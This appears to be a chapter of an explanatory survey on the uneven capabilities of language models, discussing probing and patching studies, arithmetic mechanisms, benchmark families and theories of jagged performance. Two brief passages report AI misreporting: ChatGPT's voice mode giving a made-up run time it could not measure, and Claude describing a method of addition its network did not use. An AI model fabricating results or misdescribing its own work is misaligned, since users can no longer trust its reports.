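Answers alone cannot show whether a model lacked the relevant information or had it and failed to use it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, from August 2026, looks for the information inside the network. Li and colleagues used a form of CORE-100 with four versions of each scenario. The first two are the familiar pair, one with an unstated constraint and one without the constraint. The third states the constraint in an extra sentence, and the fourth has a neutral sentence instead.

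Stating the constraint raised the accuracy of all 14 models, though only slightly for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 improved from 82.2 to 93.8 per cent. Li and colleagues report a larger gain of 21.5 points for GPT-5.4 because they compare the fourth version with the third, in which a neutral sentence had lowered every model's accuracy.

They then examined two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the network's internal numbers at one layer (one stage of its computation) to predict something about the input. This one predicted whether the prompt came from the first or second version. On scenarios left out of its training, it was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

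These figures show that the two versions leave different traces, but the versions also differ in wording, so the probe may have detected the wording and not the constraint. Even if the trace represents the constraint, later layers may not use it. If the network used the trace, a stronger probe signal should go with a stronger preference for the right action, but the rank correlation between the two at the best layer was only 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the constraint without using it. The probe may instead have detected a by-product of the wording and missed a different signal that the network does use.

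Changing the internal numbers is a more direct test. Li and colleagues ran the version that states the constraint and saved the numbers at the last token of the prompt. They then ran the version that leaves it unstated and replaced its numbers at that point with the saved ones. This technique is called activation patching. The results are average differences in log-probability between the right answer and the tempting wrong one:

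| Model | Version patched | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint unstated | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint unstated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

For Qwen3-14B, the change in the first row is equivalent to raising the odds on the right answer from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. The patch probably did more than copy a finished answer from one prompt to the other, because copying alone would have reversed the answers in the second row.

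The patch seems to have removed a performance limit, but the evidence has two gaps. The average favoured the right answer even before the patch and includes scenarios that the model already got right, so we cannot tell from it how many errors the patch corrected. The transplanted numbers also came from a prompt that stated the constraint. Qwen3-14B already answered 94.4 per cent of those prompts correctly, so we knew that it could act on a stated constraint. A better test would strengthen the signal that the probe found in the unstated version and check whether the answer improved.

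The patch did nothing for GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues call this a textbook case of information that the network has but does not use, but their definition also requires that a patch repair the failure, and only Qwen3-14B meets that definition. They acknowledge that they patched only one layer, and the relevant information in GPT-OSS-20B may be spread over several.

The study also reports that letting four models think at length cut their accuracy on the constraint-free version from 60–79 per cent to 22 per cent or less. The drop may partly reflect how the answers were graded. Qwen3-32B alone judged every answer, and GPT-5.4 had misjudged almost all answers of this type when told which constraint to look for.

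### Tracing a subtraction through a network

Researchers have a more detailed picture of arithmetic, where they can generate any number of similar questions and know every answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open-weight models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. The models answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without written working, and every number was a single token. The researchers used patching to find the parts of the network that mattered:

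1. Run the model on "226 − 68 =" and record the probability of the right answer, 158.
2. Run it on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the output of every component.
3. Run the first sum again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. If 158 becomes less likely, or 38 more likely, the component matters. Repeat for every component and many pairs of sums.

In Llama 3 8B, a few components copied the two numbers and the operation in an arithmetic problem to the final position, where later layers computed the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

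To check that they had found the whole mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything else with its average over many sums. They measured how much of the network's behaviour survived:

$$F(c)=\frac{N(c)-N(\varnothing)}{N(M)-N(\varnothing)}$$

*N* is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer. It is measured with only the chosen components (*c*), the whole network (*M*) or no components (∅) working normally. The average result was 0.96, so the chosen components accounted for nearly all of the behaviour on these sums.

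The researchers then looked at individual neurons, the smallest units of the network. About 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce correct answers, and many responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron responded strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range.

Many such nudges can add up to an exact answer. Suppose that a second neuron favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours answers between 140 and 160. The first neuron supports 31 numbers, but 158 is the only one that all three support. (The second and third neurons are invented for illustration.)

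Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind. They chose the categories of pattern after looking at the neurons, so that figure may be too high. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time, accuracy fell on sums that fitted it. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums, and that these heuristics start to form early in training.

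### Approximate size and last digit

Anthropic published a similar account of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines rough values, such as "40ish" and "60ish", and arrives at about 92.
- The other looks only at the last digits. It has stored the fact that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5.

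The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction without causing a mistake, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. This is the reverse of the potemkin cases. The model gave the right answer and described a correct method, but its network had used a different one.

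Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more orderly mechanism for three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Distance along a helix can record a number's size, while the angle around it records the number's place in a repeating cycle. In a cycle of ten steps, the angle gives the last digit. The models then add two numbers by combining their positions, much as someone adds hours on a clock face. This may be compatible with the other two accounts, since Claude's two paths also calculate size and last digit.

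### Whether such a method is shallow

Rules about the approximate size and last digit of an answer are valid arithmetic, because both follow from the numbers being added, though the term "bag of heuristics" may suggest a collection of shortcuts. Combining such rules can also give right answers to sums that the model has never seen. There are about half a million additions of whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less, and a model that had learned good rules would not need to have seen them all.

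The method works only over a limited range. An estimate within 4 of the right answer is accurate to about 4 per cent when the answer is 95. When the answer is 95,000, the estimate has to be a thousand times more precise, or the network needs further rules for the middle digits. The school method works for numbers of any length because each new column repeats the same step. Rules tuned to base ten would also give wrong last digits in base nine, which might help to explain GPT-4's trouble with base-nine sums. This is only a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4's network.

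Mechanisms like these fit the distribution-shift reading better than the missing-competence reading. They also describe only what a network does in a single pass. A model that writes out column addition needs only small sums at each stage, which it can recall, as people recall that 6 + 9 = 15. The general procedure is then in the written working, even if no single pass contains it.

### Routes without a coherent map

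Local rules can produce good results even when the picture they imply is wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. It learned to give turn-by-turn directions, and nearly every turn it chose was one a driver could make.

The researchers then reconstructed a street map consistent with the model's routes. The map was incoherent and included streets that do not exist. When they forced the model to take detours, it often failed to find a valid route to the destination.

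The near-perfect turns were weak evidence that the model had a map, because choosing a legal turn at an intersection requires only local knowledge. The model may have failed under detours because it lacked the general competence, since a driver with a map in mind could recover from a wrong turn. But if the training routes seldom included such recoveries, the detours were outside the range it had learned. The result is a reason for caution about what good predictions can establish, but it doesn't measure any chatbot's competence, because the network was small and trained only on routes.

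### Where reworded problems go wrong

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied patching to the kind of failure GSM-Symbolic had made well known. They gave three small open-weight models 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. The second version in each pair changed either the names or the number format, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the altered version.

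| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips after a new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flipped answers that patching restored | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flipped answers that the best repair corrected | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates are high, but they omit answers that changed from wrong to right. They therefore overstate the loss of accuracy and do not contradict Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that new names barely changed average scores.

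Han and colleagues converted the numbers at each layer into a provisional prediction to find where the predictions for the original and altered versions diverged. They diverged about two layers earlier when the answer flipped than when it did not, a real but small difference. Their best layer-based predictor of flips distinguished a flip from a non-flip in at most 68 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would score 50.

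The patching test copied a model's internal numbers from its run on the original problem into its run on the altered one, a layer at a time, to check whether the right answer came back. In Llama 3 the right answer usually came back, so that model's errors seem to pass through a narrow part of the network. In the other two models, the effect of the alteration was apparently spread too widely for a patch at one layer to undo.

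Han and colleagues also tried deleting components. In Qwen2.5, where patching had restored nothing, removing one layer's attention component restored 24 of the 60 answers. They counted a problem as a success if the deletion worked at any layer, which gave each problem 28 chances. On some problems, the model may have been so close to producing the right answer that almost any disturbance could have restored it.

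Attempts to repair the models worked best on Llama 3, as expected from the patching results. But each pattern of failure was represented by only one model, so the difference might come from something else about Llama 3. Even the best repair for Llama 3, which added a fixed correction to its internal numbers, left nearly nine in ten errors uncorrected.

These models could answer the original problem correctly, and changing a name does not change the arithmetic. This suggests a limit on performance rather than competence, unless the models had memorised some of the originals. Patching cannot rule out memorisation, because the activations copied from the original problem could carry a remembered answer as easily as a calculated one.

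## How uneven performance is across tasks and domains

Patching can show how a single answer goes wrong, but measuring how uneven a model's abilities are requires many kinds of task and enough repeats to tell a weak spot from an occasional slip. Google DeepMind designed Humanity's First Exam to do this for tasks that people find easy. Its 544 elementary prompts include the ones about the steaming mugs and the neon sign.

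### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues started with model errors that people had shared on X and Reddit. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts drawn from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They then divided the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities, such as manipulating symbols by a rule or obeying an instruction that forbids the most natural answer. The finished exam covers 20 of these abilities with 136 families of four prompts. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 79 families include images and 57 are text only.

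The results use two measures that pull in opposite directions. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a prompt correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^k) are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With *p* = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99 per cent and pass^4 is 66 per cent. Researchers usually estimate pass^k from a slightly larger number of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts were right, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no mistake:

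$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The 18 models in the study answered each prompt six times. Under this formula, a model that gets one of its six answers wrong has a pass^4 of 5/15, or one third, for that prompt.

The exam's strict measure, family pass^4, requires a model to get all 16 answers in a family right, while the lenient measure, family pass@4, requires it to solve the family only once. The top five models all scored 100 per cent on the lenient measure but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the difference between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

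A perfect lenient score suggests that the models have the abilities but use them unreliably. But it is weaker evidence when a question has few plausible answers. A model that guessed among four possible numbers of mugs would be right at least once in four attempts 68 per cent of the time.

### Errors that cluster

The fall from 96–98 per cent on single attempts to 85.8 per cent on whole families looks like a hidden fault, but any model that makes occasional mistakes will do worse when it has to be right 16 times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, answered 97.8 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, as Faisal reports. If its errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, it would pass

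$$0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$$

or 70 per cent of families. It actually passed 92.4 per cent. The other leading models also did better than independent errors would allow, since single-attempt scores of 96 to 98 per cent would give family scores of only 52 to 72 per cent.

Astra's mistakes must therefore cluster in a small number of families. It makes an average of 0.35 mistakes per 16 answers but fails only 7.6 per cent of families, so a failed family contains between four and five mistakes on average. If its mistakes were independent, it would fail 30 per cent of families and usually make one mistake in each failed family.

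This pattern is better evidence of specific weak spots than the drop itself. It also means that retrying may not help much, because the second attempt is likely to be difficult for the same reason as the first. Most families, however, seem quite safe. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy could fail most tasks with many steps. At 97 per cent accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps, assuming errors are independent. But it could complete a much longer task if it always gets the steps in that task right.

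The averages don't show whether one variant in a failed family fails nearly every time or all four fail occasionally. With only 136 families, Astra's score also has a chance error of about 4 or 5 points either way.

### How the prompts were chosen

Kelly and colleagues looked for prompts that models fail, so their exam was bound to show some unevenness. They ran each seed prompt four times on GPT-5.5 and on two models each from Google and Anthropic. They kept a prompt if a model made at least one mistake on it and if it was also simple, relatable and surprising to fail.

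At least one mistake in 20 attempts is a weak criterion for selecting a prompt. If every model had a 3 per cent chance of error on each attempt, a prompt would meet it 46 per cent of the time. Some of the seeds may therefore have been selected because of one model's chance error, and newer models would do well on those without having improved. The selection would also put the five models used for it at a disadvantage in any comparison with other models.

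The team also selected seeds that people tended to get right. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters had answered each seed correctly, which guarantees a human score of at least 75 per cent. The best models still beat the raters on single attempts, even though this part of the selection favoured people.

Misreading an image accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, including 31 per cent that involved a position, direction or path and 23 per cent that involved a count. Only 58 per cent of the prompts contain images, so wrong answers must have been about twice as common on prompts with images as on text-only prompts, or more if some errors on the image prompts had other causes.

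### Olympiad problems and clock faces

The best-known contrast is between competition mathematics and telling the time, as shown in R&D World's summary of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual review of AI. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in the Index was right 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people.

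| Test | Best AI result | Human result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 93% | 81.2% (experts) | +11.8 points |
| ClockBench, analogue clocks | 50.1% | 90.1% | −40.0 points |
| PaperArena, research questions that draw on scientific papers | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD-level experts) | −44.7 points |

The human results matter because a raw score depends partly on how hard the test is. A model that scored 93 per cent on one test and 50 on another might have an even profile if people scored the same. But experts and ordinary adults are different baselines, and clock reading is the only one of these tasks that nearly everyone learns.

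A general weakness in vision doesn't explain the clock result well, because the best models came within 0.4 points of the best human expert on MMMU, a set of questions about diagrams, charts and tables. A model may be able to answer an MMMU question from a rough view of the picture and a lot of background knowledge, but to read a clock it needs the exact angles of the hands. Positions and directions were also the largest source of errors in Humanity's First Exam.

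Some tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, so models' uneven performance is not simply the reverse of human difficulty. Models outperform chemists on average on one chemistry test but score below 20 per cent at replicating astrophysics papers, which people also find difficult. They seem to do better at answering questions about science than at carrying out long pieces of research.

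A list like this may exaggerate or hide the unevenness of any one model, because the best result on each test can come from a different model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test in which the same nine models did every task. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had each one write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. GPT-6.2 Astra also excelled at playing a toy piano and using an abacus, so its performance was extremely uneven even within one test. The main difficulty was grasping objects, which depends on the robot's hands and sensors as well as the model.

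### The experiment behind the jagged frontier

The usual name for this pattern, the "jagged frontier", comes from an experiment with 758 management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave some of them GPT-4 and compared their work with that of consultants without AI. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of more than 40 per cent higher quality.

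The researchers also chose one task outside those abilities, and on it consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The "frontier" is the boundary between the two kinds of task, and it is "jagged" because tasks that look about equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it.

The experiment measured people working with GPT-4, not the model alone. It also used a single task, chosen because GPT-4 would do badly on it, so we can't infer how common such tasks are. The result does show why unevenness matters in practice. If the consultants using GPT-4 had known where it was unreliable, they could have ignored it there and done as well as those working without it.

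### Gaps that close, and the software around a model

Some gaps close within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments whose rules and goal the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was about 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. The July score already showed that the March result was not a fixed limit of language models.

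GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on the harness. It scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness with OpenAI features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference is larger than the gain between July and September.

These results support the performance-limit explanation for part of the gap, because most of the failures disappeared without any change to the model. They don't show that a similar change would have prevented the March models' failures. A score on a long interactive task measures the model together with the software around it, so uneven scores across tasks can reflect which tasks have good software.

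An experiment with real robots by the company Robocurve supports the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new controls that let it adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts are few, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

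Sometimes a model fails at a task because it lacks an obvious tool. R&D World describes a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped the timing after a few seconds. ChatGPT reported 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Without one, it could not have measured the time however much it understood, but a competent system would have said so.

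### A common factor in benchmark scores

Other evidence seems to contradict the picture of jagged abilities. When researchers compare many models on many benchmarks, the models that do well on one usually do well on the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in human intelligence tests and summarised it with a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts part of their score on every test. For language models, the score of model *i* on test *j* can be written as

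$$x_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\,g_i+e_{ij}$$

Here *μ*_j is the average score of all models on the test, *g*_i is the model's general level, and *λ*_j is how strongly the test depends on that level. The remainder, *e*_ij, is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. If *g* has a variance of 1 and the remainder on test *j* has a variance of *σ*_j², the general factor's share of the variance is

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\sum_j(\lambda_j^2+\sigma_j^2)}$$

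This share can be large. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied a closely related method to publicly available models' scores on standard benchmarks. The first component, which reflected general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 per cent.

A result like this is compatible with very uneven abilities, because the variance is about differences *between models* on each test. The formula separates out the average score on each test, *μ*_j, before it measures anything. If every model is bad at clocks, that shared weakness is part of the average. Three invented models show the effect:

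| | Mathematics | Science | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 65 | 25 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 40 |

One number per model is enough to predict every score in this table, so a general factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model is uneven in the same way, scoring 50 points lower on clocks than on mathematics.

Tests on which every model gets the same score don't contribute to the factor. In the robot test, the models' overall scores ranged from 29.1 to 71.0, but all nine got full marks on the warehouse task, so it had no variance to explain. ARC-AGI-3 would have contributed almost nothing to the factor in March, when even the best model scored close to zero, although it showed one of the largest gaps between models and people.

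The general factor's share of the variance also depends on which models researchers include. General ability varies widely in a sample that runs from small, old models to large, new ones. Suppose the factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in such a sample. Among the strongest models alone, the spread in general ability might be half as wide, which makes its variance a quarter as large. If the remaining variance stays the same, the factor's share falls to 50 per cent (0.2 out of 0.4). Someone choosing between two leading models may therefore learn less from an overall score than the 80 per cent suggests.

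### Studies that emphasise the differences

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, argue against a single general factor. They tested 304 models in Chinese on 207,843 items, arranged by subject and by the kind of ability required. They conclude that modern models are highly specialised, mainly because rankings depend on how much weight each ability gets. Switching between general, professional and reasoning weights shifted a model's rank by up to 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on traditional benchmarks. One model fell from 8th place to 32nd when professional tasks counted for more.

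Changes in rank are weak evidence of specialisation. If the reported change of 11.4 places is an average over all the models, it is less than 4 per cent of a list of 304. Where many models have nearly equal scores, a one-point difference can move a model past a dozen others, even if a general factor accounts for most of the variance. Measurement error has the same effect, and Fang and colleagues tested each model on only a sample of the items to save money. Low correlations between abilities would be stronger evidence. The team reports that pilot data suggested this, as improvement in law, for example, did not guarantee improvement in logic. But even a high correlation would fit that description if it were imperfect.

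Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, measured the profiles more directly. They chose 18 basic capabilities, including kinds of memory, control of attention, understanding of objects and space, and social understanding. A language model rated each benchmark question from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability it demands. The researchers then used the results to estimate the level of demand at which each of six AI systems starts to fail. They compare this with knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is more useful for predicting her next jump than knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her past attempts, because that percentage depends on where the bar was.

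They found that performance varied more across capabilities than across model families. The invented table would lead us to expect this, since its profiles are uneven but similar in shape. The result also agrees with the robot test, in which all nine models steered well around packages but failed to load the washing machine. It fits the finding of a strong general factor too, because two models with profiles of the same shape differ mainly in their overall level of performance.

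The size of the unevenness is less certain, because it depends on the rating scales. Prunty and colleagues meant level 1 to be a demand that most adults could meet and level 5 one that only a small minority could, but they set these levels by judgement rather than by testing a human population. If level 3 for spatial understanding is harder than level 3 for memory, a system with even abilities would look weak at spatial tasks. The researchers suggest extending the method to people, whose results on the same questions would provide a common scale.

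## Why performance differs between domains

Capability profiles show where a model is weak but not why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including what developers can reward in training, how a model takes in text and pictures, and which tasks its training covered. These explanations can overlap, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different results.

### Verifiable rewards

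In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that models improve fastest at tasks they can practise. To practise a task, a model must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and a program must be able to score each attempt. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. Karpathy expects slower progress in creative and strategic work and in tasks that need common sense. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" for every subject, but no such product had appeared when The Decoder published *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* in 2026.

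If this is the main cause, tasks with equally good automatic checks should improve at about the same rate. Clock reading is a problem for that prediction. A program can draw a clock showing any time and check the answer, yet the best model in the 2026 AI Index was right only half the time. Karpathy has since added that revenue influences which tasks developers train on. That could explain the poor clock reading, but it changes the theory, because performance would then depend on which tasks developers trained on rather than which ones they could have.

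*Trace* (2026) tried such training on visual tasks that a program generates and checks. Training raised accuracy on new examples of the same tasks from 24 to 41 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 34 to 52 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one, which still got nearly half of the answers wrong.

### Whether training on mathematics carries over

Training with verifiable rewards would cause little unevenness if the gains spread to every other subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in two separate ways, by reinforcement learning with checked answers and by imitation of a stronger model's written solutions. The table gives the model's scores in per cent.

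| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio was 29 per cent on tests that need little reasoning. Nearly nine-tenths of that figure comes from CoQA, where the starting score was so low that the model may have been answering in the wrong format. The model's ability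 to follow instructions barely changed.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts per run, varying the questions and the type of reward separately. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 26.5 to 64.2 per cent.

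Another run used only chat prompts and a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score whole answers. This raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 79.4 per cent and the score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2 per cent. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers had raised the mathematics score only slightly higher, to 79.8 per cent.

Most of the gain in mathematics therefore did not require an automatic check, which counts against a strict version of Karpathy's argument. However, most of the gain in mathematics and code appeared with only 1,000 prompts, so the training may mainly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Training with checked answers also kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems, and that lead might grow in the much longer training that leading developers use.

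Other studies have conflicting results on which subjects help each other. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent but made programming worse, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it improved programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other subjects interfered more with mathematics and science than with puzzles and logic.

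Differences in the starting models might explain some of the disagreement. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how well the earlier training on text covered a subject. Transfer from mathematics seems real but incomplete, so training mostly on subjects with checkable answers would still leave a model's performance uneven.

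### Letters inside tokens and detail in pictures

A model can also fail because the form of its input hides what the question asks about. The usual example is counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". Suppose that a model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". (As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, the split differs between models.) The network receives a code number for each token, such as 12, 507 and 9,310, and these numbers don't show any letters. To count the *r*s, it has to:

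1. Recall how each token is spelled, which it can only have learned from its training: s-t-r, a-w, b-e-r-r-y.
2. Count the *r*s in each token: one, none and two.
3. Add them up to get three.

A model that answers immediately has to do all of this without writing out any steps. If it first writes the word with spaces between the letters, each letter usually becomes a separate token that it can count.

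*CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting letters depended only weakly on how a word was split into tokens and much more on how many times the letter occurred, so counting itself seems to be a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4 also miscounted lists of whole words, where the spelling didn't matter. Tokens may still contribute, because *CharBench* compared one way of splitting words with another, and every split that groups letters together hides them to some extent.

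By November 2025, leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) nevertheless reports failures on misspelled and made-up words, found after a few attempts. For example, Gemini failed on a prompt that added an extra *r* to "strawberry" and a confusing remark in parentheses. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often models fail, and there seem to be no published error rates for the leading models of late 2026.

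An image encoder similarly converts a picture into a limited set of numbers, which may lose details such as the exact angle of a clock hand. This could explain why extra reasoning helped so little with the visual prompts in Humanity's First Exam. If detail is missing, enlarging the relevant part of the picture should help more than reasoning for longer about the original. The gains in *Trace* suggest that missing detail is not the only problem, unless the training also improved the encoder.

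### Distance from known examples

Gaps in what a model has learned could produce unevenness even if every task had a suitable format and reward. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes this mathematically, using four simplifying assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
- The AI knows the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length.
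- The right answer varies randomly from one task to the next, following a process called Brownian motion, so it is harder to predict far from a known point.
- Between two known points, the AI makes the best possible estimate, which lies on a straight line between the two known answers.

For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

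The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

The average gap is 1/*λ* long. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap it falls in is 2/*λ* long on average. The expected error is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice the error calculated from the average gap length.

Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on long spans. The average span they experience is

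$$0.2\times 2+0.8\times 8=6.8\text{ metres}$$

Users may similarly encounter more errors than a benchmark suggests, but only if the benchmark gives too little weight to the long gaps. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would give the right average error rate. Real users may also prefer common tasks, which training covers well, in which case they would encounter fewer errors than Gans's calculation implies.

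Doubling the number of known points in the bridge example shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average falls to 2.5 metres and the experienced average to 3.4. Both have halved, so the ratio between them is unchanged. In Gans's model, adding knowledge at random reduces errors without making performance relatively more even. Developers could do better by collecting data for the weak areas, which Gans treats as a separate kind of investment.

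Gans's model predicts that errors increase with distance from familiar examples, which fits GPT-4's failures on rare ciphers. Its prediction about scaling would be wrong if larger models' weak areas caught up with their strong ones without developers targeting the weak areas. Gans does not test either prediction on a real system.

### Competition for training effort

A model might also neglect an ability because training rewards something else more strongly. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget. Each training step changes the network slightly. If the step is expected to change ability *i* by an amount Δ_i, that ability's share of the effort is

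$$E_i=\frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j|\Delta_j|}$$

They argue that gains will be uneven when a few abilities keep receiving most of the effort. With a fixed budget, putting more effort into one ability leaves less for the others, so they improve less unless they have enough in common with it to benefit too.

For a single step, the link between effort and gains is true almost by definition, because the shares of effort are calculated from the expected gains. The proof for a whole training run has a gap, because the assumptions allow some training steps to be more effective than others. An ability that received half as much effort as another could gain as much if it received that effort when steps were twice as effective.

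Shu and Wei's theory makes two predictions that are more useful than its proof. Shares measured early in training should predict later unevenness better than model size does, and adding a training objective for a neglected ability should restore it. Both predictions remain untested because the theory comes from a single preprint with no experiments.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports an experiment on a related idea. In each round of an artificial game, a small network reads four records, each adding a weight to one of five slots. A high total in slot 1 switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode determines the odds for the next round, which the network has to predict. The totals in the other four slots are irrelevant.

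Tsiokos then used probes to read the totals from inside three trained networks. For slot 1, a simple probe's accuracy rose from 26–37 per cent before training to 97–98 per cent afterwards. For the other slots, it fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent. A more powerful probe's accuracy on those slots fell only from about 60 to 38 per cent. This means much of the information was still there but harder to read. In a version of the game where any slot could matter, the simple probe could read all five totals 88–95 per cent of the time.

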